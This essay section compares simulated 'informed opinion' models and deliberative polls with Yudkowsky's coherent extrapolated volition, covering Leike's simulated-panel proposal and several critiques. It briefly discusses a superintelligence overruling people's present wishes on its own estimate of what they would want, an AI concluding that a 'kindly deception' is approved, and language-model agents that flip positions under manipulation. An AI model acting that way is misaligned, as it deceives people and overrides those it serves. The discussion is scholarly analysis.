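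Brennan's label fits better than Ahlstrom-Vij allows. In the earlier example, the informed members of Group A (18% of the public) and Group B (24% of the public) determine the result for everyone. Each informed member of Group A counts for 3.3 people (60 ÷ 18), and each informed member of Group B for 1.7 (40 ÷ 24). If every uninformed person changed her answer, the estimate would still be 52%, because uninformed people affect it through their backgrounds, not their answers.

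Leaving out the interaction term, as Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum model appears to do, can even make simulated support fall when actual support rises. Without the term, the simulation for the same public gives 55.6% support. If support among uninformed members of Group B then rises from 50% to 60%, and nobody else changes their mind, the simulated figure falls to 54.6%. Since informed people's answers are the same as before, the extra support among the uninformed makes knowledge appear to reduce support, and the model applies that apparent effect to Group A as well. Some uninformed citizens would therefore hurt a policy by supporting it. In certain ranked-choice elections, a candidate can also lose by gaining support, but it would still be reasonable to object to this.

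Ahlstrom-Vij's defence depends on the argument from regret. An uninformed citizen loses nothing when the model replaces her answer if informed preferences really are people's own, but she loses her vote if that argument fails, as it seems to for values. He calls his proposal radical, controversial and incomplete, and acknowledges that it relies on philosophical theories that not everyone accepts. Rejecting his theory of preferences seems at least as reasonable as suspecting a hidden bias in the model, and he cannot answer that objection by offering a better model.

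He also considers the objection that it is paternalistic to tell people what they really prefer, and that the same reasoning would allow a model to decide whom they should marry. He replies that a marriage mainly affects the people in it, whereas a vote affects everyone. That is a reason to hold voters to a higher standard, but it doesn't show that the model has correctly estimated what they want.

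Another worry is that people won't accept the results. Ahlstrom-Vij cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people will go along with a decision against them if they feel that someone listened. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks a long interview would give people that feeling better than a ballot does, even in a protest movement that turned out to have an informed majority against it. A movement that wins 53% of the actual answers but loses once the model has adjusted them is a harder case, because its members would know that officials had listened and then changed the result.

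He also says that citizens would have a new reason to learn about politics, because they would want to act on their real preferences. They would also want to score well on the quiz because high scorers have far more influence, and parties could coach their supporters to pass it without teaching them anything about the policies at stake.

### Citizens who weren't in the room

James Fishkin thinks the results of deliberative polls should carry weight as a recommendation, because they show what the public would conclude if it had a good opportunity to consider the issue. Real people reach these conclusions and can explain them, so the polls avoid some of the problems with modelled democracy.

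In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such panels authority over everyone else. A random sample resembles the public when it arrives, but by the end it has learned and discussed things the public hasn't, as the organisers intended. Other citizens then have to defer to people they didn't choose and can't vote out, without having followed the reasoning themselves. Lafont thinks this blind deference is incompatible with democratic self-government.

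A patient who follows her doctor's advice can usually assume that they both want her to get well, but a citizen can't assume that most members of a panel of ordinary citizens share her values, even if they have nothing to gain. Suppose 60% of the participants end up supporting a new prison, and she opposes it because she cares most about rehabilitation. If only 30% of the participants with her priorities support the prison, she has hardly any reason to change her mind. But if 70% of them do, and most had opposed it at first, she has a good reason to find out what persuaded them.

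Organisers could publish these breakdowns along with the arguments that participants found convincing. That would also meet Shemmer's condition, since people outside the panel could examine the justification for its advice. Lafont accepts panels meant to provoke public debate or challenge existing policy, but objects when they become a substitute for persuading everyone else.

Many members of the Australian panel gave up on a directly elected president after deciding that an election would make the office political. A journalist who explained this change of mind, as well as reporting that 73% of the panel backed the republic, would have given readers an argument to accept or reject before they voted. With the figure alone, readers could only decide whether to trust a group of strangers.

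## What do these results imply for coherent extrapolated volition?

Voters can ignore the advice of a deliberative panel they distrust, but they couldn't ignore a powerful AI that acted on its own estimate of what they would want if they knew more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do roughly this for humanity as a whole. He described the goal but not how to build an AI that would pursue it. He thought the harder problem was designing an AI that wouldn't wipe people out by mistake, for example by filling the solar system with tiny smiling faces because somebody had trained it to make people smile.

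### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Extrapolating it is easy because a Fred who knows one more fact is almost the same person. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone wants to know how he would program a superintelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Chance events during those years might change his answer, and he might change so much that today's Fred would not recognise him.

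Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how much can go wrong:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable the wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

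The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act where they cohere. Coherence rises with the number of people who agree and the strength of their wishes, and falls when others disagree, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would love cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI would have a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecake. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should stop and call a programmer or shut down safely.

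All this is only meant as a starting point. The AI would first work out what process people would want in place of the one its programmers wrote, and that process might not involve extrapolation.

Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition "already obsolete" because he thought he had mixed up a starting process with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He worried that requiring broad agreement from the start would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. The LessWrong wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* overstates this when it says he considered the idea itself obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

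Years after proposing coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky still defended it as a goal. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the technical explanation site Arbital, he calls it the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, provided its makers are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated target. He therefore thinks it is unsuitable for a first attempt, which should instead be an AI with a limited task.

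Yudkowsky was more doubtful in a note he added in 2023. One way to settle conflicts is to imagine delegates bargaining on people's behalf, with each delegate getting an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, who value the best future at +1 and hell at −100. If the talks fail, everyone else faces a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, an average of −0.01. They would do better to hand the whole future to the 1% in return for not creating hell, which leaves them with 0. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement his proposal, even with a long time to deliberate.

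### Taking the clauses one at a time

Under the 2004 definition, coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish if they "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Simulations and deliberative polls test parts of some of these conditions.

Both methods test part of "knew more". The people who changed their answers after learning the size of the foreign aid budget were in much the same position as Fred with his boxes. But Arbital's version is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, which could include facts nobody has discovered yet. No survey respondent knows those facts, and no expert can tell a panel about them. If every expert shared a mistake, both methods would repeat it, whereas extrapolation is supposed to correct it.

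"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who with another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. A simulation adds no thinking time. A deliberative poll adds a few days, but participants spend them listening as well as thinking, so the result can't isolate the effect of thinking. Li and colleagues came closer to isolating it with seven minutes of private writing, which made no clear difference to how much opinions changed overall, but a year of thought might have a different effect.

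Neither method tests whether people would become "more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but really Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Neblo's study comes closest to testing this, because students' cold feelings towards Black people had less influence on their views about affirmative action after discussion. But Neblo didn't report whether the students had wanted this. Organisers of a deliberative poll could ask people at the start which of their motives they would like to be rid of, and then check whether only those motives lost influence.

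Yudkowsky included the phrase "had grown up farther together" in his definition of coherent extrapolated volition because he didn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell. Simulations involve no contact between people, and deliberative polls bring together a deliberately varied group of strangers for only a weekend. After America in One Room, participants went back to their usual company, and most of the changes in their policy views had faded ten months later. We can infer little from this about what would happen to people who kept talking to each other for decades.

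### How far can a survey reach?

A reader once asked Yudkowsky whether he meant to extrapolate trends from the wishes of past and present people. He replied that he meant a detailed model of each person's mind, good enough to estimate what that person would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty. A simulation of informed opinion is much closer to extrapolating trends than to modeling each mind.

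Extending the Brexit model shows why the difference matters. In Ahlstrom-Vij's main version, the top quiz score was 0.83 standard deviations above the average, and assigning that score to everyone raised Remain's share from 49.4% to 54.5%. If we treat the electorate as one average voter, the log-odds of voting Remain rise by about 0.25 for each standard deviation of knowledge. A voter ten standard deviations above average would have a 92% chance of voting Remain, and one twenty above would have a chance of over 99%. This near-unanimity comes from the equation, not from any evidence in the survey, because log-odds that keep rising in a straight line always push the probability towards 100%.

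A survey can also only capture opinions that people hold at the time. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If a pollster had surveyed Americans in 1800 and found hardly anyone in favour, informed or uninformed, a simulation based on the results would have shown an informed public opposed to it. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to find today's equivalent mistakes. A deliberative poll can do slightly better than a simulation because participants can arrive at a position that none of them held at the start, as they did in one of Neblo's studies when they rejected the organisers' options. But they still reason with the moral ideas of their own time.

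Researchers could measure the distance of a smaller change. They could take the result of a simulation or a deliberative poll, explain it with the best arguments on each side to people who weren't involved, and see how many readily agree. If most do, the result is a short distance from the public's present views. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should go no further than that, and if Fred, the person being helped, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By this rule, evidence that informed Australians would have backed the 1999 republic was a reason to put the panel's arguments to the voters, but not to overrule them. He makes an exception for a powerful AI because granting Fred a disastrous wish after he ignored a warning would hardly be helping him.

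Yudkowsky leaves some room for crude methods. He thinks that if people mainly want what he calls emergency first aid for civilisation, the extrapolation may not need much detail, and even very rough models of living people might get some of it right. Populations may also be easier to predict than individuals. He imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. The differing estimates for Remain show that survey models are not close to that precision even on a familiar question, but they might be precise enough for a question on which nearly everyone agreed.

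### Who decides what stays the same?

Ahlstrom-Vij's model keeps each person's religion fixed, and his main version also fixes party. The numbers of Christians, Muslims and atheists therefore stay the same however much the simulated voters learn. This assumes either that nobody's religion depends on a factual mistake, or that anyone who lost or found a faith would no longer be the person whose wishes the researcher wants to estimate.

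Yudkowsky lets extrapolation change people's religious beliefs, and explains why with a thought experiment. Some al-Qaeda programmers are building a superintelligence and fear making a terrible mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist with the same job. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless because he would never do it. They would tell him to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate those of everyone in the world, and they ought to follow the same advice themselves. Each side can accept this because each can hope that the other would change its mind if it knew more. A model that held religion fixed would rule out such a change on either side.

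But if everything can change, it is hard to say why the result belongs to the original person. Yudkowsky's answer is that the AI would ask Fred which of his desires to include before asking what his volition is. Researchers could try a modest version of this by asking survey respondents which commitments an estimate of their informed opinion should preserve. One Catholic may see her faith as a conclusion she would give up if the evidence went against it, while another sees it as the centre of who she is. The model could then hold religion fixed only for the second woman.

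Asking people whether they want their taste for harsh punishment to count would help researchers decide whether to control for authoritarian attitudes. Ahlstrom-Vij could only average the results of models with and without that control. People's answers would not show whether authoritarian attitudes cause ignorance or result from it, but they would give researchers a reason to choose one model that doesn't depend on the researchers' own views.

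People's answers about what to preserve might themselves change with more information, so the procedure needs a starting point. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can find out how a person would define wisdom if she were wiser without first having some definition of "wiser". In his view, one can only start with her present judgment, extrapolate a little, ask the new version of her, and repeat, while tracking the growing distance from her present self.

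Some people's present wishes are not enough to extrapolate from. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old infant's mind contains no plan to become a human adult, so extrapolating only what is there might produce a strange and powerful infant. Most people would want the child to grow up, but that wish comes from the people around her. Deliberative polls avoid this problem by inviting adults, but Arbital's version of coherent extrapolated volition counts everyone alive, including young children and members of uncontacted tribes, partly because leaving out the powerless would be unfair.

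### Would humanity's wishes converge?

At America in One Room, Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the polarized proposals. It is tempting to conclude that they would agree if they kept going. Suppose that each weekend of discussion removes the same share of whatever disagreement discussion is able to remove. Then

gap after n weekends = L + (g − L) × rⁿ

where g is the gap at the start, L is the gap that would remain however long people talked, and r is the share of the removable gap that survives each weekend. The table compares two invented cases on a ten-point scale.

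| Weekends | Agreement in the end (L = 0, r = 0.75) | Lasting disagreement (L = 2, r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.06 |

After one weekend the two cases look identical. A second weekend would separate them by a quarter of a point, which a poll of a few hundred people could easily miss. Real opinions may also not follow such a regular curve, and some of the narrowing in Dallas reversed within a year.

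People's views can also move in the same direction without getting much closer. In Meta's 2023 forum, support for letting chatbots use past conversations, if users know about it and can delete them, rose in all four participating countries. The gap between the most and least supportive countries was 11 points before the forum and 10 points after. The shared rise is weak evidence that people in different countries respond to similar reasons, but the participants had all read material from the same organisers.

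Lasting disagreement is also weak evidence that people's wishes would never cohere. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why extrapolation might shrink disagreements, including that many rest on simple questions of fact. A weekend is long enough to correct only some factual mistakes. Republicans and Democrats still disagreed about foreign aid after KFF told them how much the country spends on it, but part of that disagreement may have been about what aid achieves, which is also a factual question.

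Organisers of deliberative polls choose contested subjects, so their results cover the questions on which extrapolated wishes are least likely to cohere. They don't poll people on whether machines should exterminate humanity, the sort of question on which, according to Arbital, extrapolated wishes are likely to agree. The proposal requires little agreement beyond that. If people coherently want to survive but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and not interfere with their choice of toppings. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) adds that with enough resources, groups who disagree might live side by side. This works for people who care mainly about their own lives, but not for someone who thinks her neighbours are doing something gravely wrong, as opponents of abortion and of factory farming often do.

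Deliberative polls could come closer to measuring coherence in Yudkowsky's sense if they recorded more than average positions. Pollsters could ask how much each person cares about an issue, and put the same question in two forms to see who contradicts themselves. They might then find that a proposal's 60% support comes mostly from people who care little about the issue or answer inconsistently.

People's extrapolated wishes could be perfectly coherent and still be bad. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of people, if fully extrapolated, would let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He refuses to rule out that outcome in advance, because programmers who did so would be imposing their own morality on everyone. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and say only yes or no. The later version on Arbital gives a similar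 veto to the extrapolated wishes of the AI's builders, followed by a second attempt that leaves out anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. A deliberative panel that reached complete agreement would also need outside critics, because its members could agree on something bad.

### Deliberation in place of extrapolation

Several writers have proposed using deliberation to do part of the work that Yudkowsky gave to extrapolation. The closest to his idea is Leike (2023), in *Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models*. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wanted a fairer way to decide how AI systems should answer questions that turn on values, such as what to say about abortion. His procedure has four steps:

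1. Collect difficult questions about values from conversations with chatbots.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about them, with an AI assistant to supply facts, and record everything.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions.
4. Have the model simulate deliberations on new questions, and combine the results into an answer.

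A user who objected to a chatbot's reply could press a button, start a simulated panel on whether the reply was appropriate, and read the whole discussion. A real panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could hold one for each of the millions of such questions. Leike wanted people to keep making the important decisions themselves.

Leike presents his proposal as a step towards Yudkowsky's goal but acknowledges how far short it falls. To reach that goal, the simulated people would have to revise their views over time and make moral progress themselves. In his proposal, developers instead wait for real people to change their minds and then record new deliberations, so moral progress can be no faster than it is among humans. He also sees a problem with making the simulated people cleverer, because education and critical thinking tend to change people's values. This is the same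 difficulty about fixed traits, which he does not resolve.

Leike lists other drawbacks, including stereotypes in the model and the lack of anyone to hold responsible for a bad decision. He also warned that simulating people changing their minds was technically hard. The Korean experiments suggest that it still is, since agents changed their answers almost as much after speaking alone as after a discussion. However, those agents had not been through Leike's third step, and a model trained on recordings of real deliberation might do better.

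Two other proposals would require less extrapolation because they stay close to what living people say about themselves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends research on AI that helps people think through information and reach decisions they endorse on reflection, partly so that they can supervise powerful systems. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, divide the problem into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target and training a model on it. They work on the first two parts.

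Collecting judgments is not enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition, though. *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* treats that project, which asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, as an implementation of it. But the project's users gave quick answers to short scenarios, with no briefing and nobody to argue with. In Yudkowsky's terms, these answers are decisions, which are the starting point for extrapolation.

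At the other extreme, the AI could do the reflecting. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. This would avoid locking in today's values, which is also one of Yudkowsky's aims. But evidence about how people change their minds can't show whether an AI would change in ways those people would endorse. In the Korean study, one model's agents nearly always switched sides when researchers presented an opposing argument as the agent's own. An AI would have to overcome that kind of weakness before changes in its values could count as reflection.

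### Does the analogy fail?

Some critics think there is nothing for either method to approximate. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal that an AI could uncover. On this view, people have the morality of their own culture, and a fundamentalist and an atheist need not end up wanting the same thing, however long they argue. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Masley argues in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that deliberation is a good model for specific government decisions, but that taken to the extreme it implies everyone must eventually agree on every contested value.

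Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, so researchers can seldom capture those preferences objectively. A deliberative poll would then partly create the opinion it is meant to measure. This may well be true, but Yudkowsky's idea of spread allows for it. If two fair booklets, or the same speakers in two different orders, lead similar groups to different conclusions, the public has no single informed wish on the subject, and an AI that followed his proposal should leave the matter open. Repeating a poll under varied conditions is one of the few ways to identify such subjects.

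Coherent extrapolated volition also differs from deliberative polling in its politics. Hibbard (2005) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the proposal discounted the politics that would come before any superintelligence. According to a comment on the Arbital page, giving every living person equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which seems more likely to start a fight than prevent one. Deliberative polls have avoided such fights partly because they usually only advise.

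*Position* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal can't begin until somebody has solved the whole problem of extrapolation. It prefers to start with a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. These help with almost any goal, and people can already check at least accuracy and competence. The floor would still require honesty if an AI concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception. This is a good argument against relying on informed preferences alone, and it also applies to deliberative polls, since a real panel might approve of the same deception.

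The reply to the sceptics is that a crude measure people can inspect is safer than a sophisticated one they can't. Participants in a deliberative poll can say what changed their minds, and critics can read the booklet and rerun the poll with a different one. Yudkowsky's safety rule is to trust nothing until it visibly works better than you do. This rule is hard to apply to his proposal, because people who look at the result may be tempted to override it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who program an AI with the procedure, look at the future it would bring, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse to look, a programming error might destroy them. People can follow the small steps of a deliberative poll, so they have less reason to choose between trusting the result blindly and vetoing it.

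The reply doesn't cover everything that people can read, though, since a simulated discussion can have a convincing transcript and hardly affect the result. Being open to inspection also doesn't make the opinions people form over a weekend close to what they would think after growing for another fifty years. The reply works best when the crude measure is used as a warning, as Kroner Dale and colleagues do when they judge chatbots against deliberative polls.

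The same approach could be used to test a system said to extrapolate human wishes. Its makers would publish its predictions for a new deliberative poll before the participants met, including what different groups would think and how a second booklet would change the result. Leike regards agreement with real panels as the measure closest to what matters, though also the most expensive. On the Shin-Kori reactors, every simulation did worse than assuming that nobody would change sides. If a system failed in this way, there would be no reason to trust its predictions of what people would want after decades of reflection. If it succeeded, it would have earned some trust for predictions about short periods of deliberation, and its makers could then try it on a panel that met every year for five or ten years, with new facts and new critics each time.
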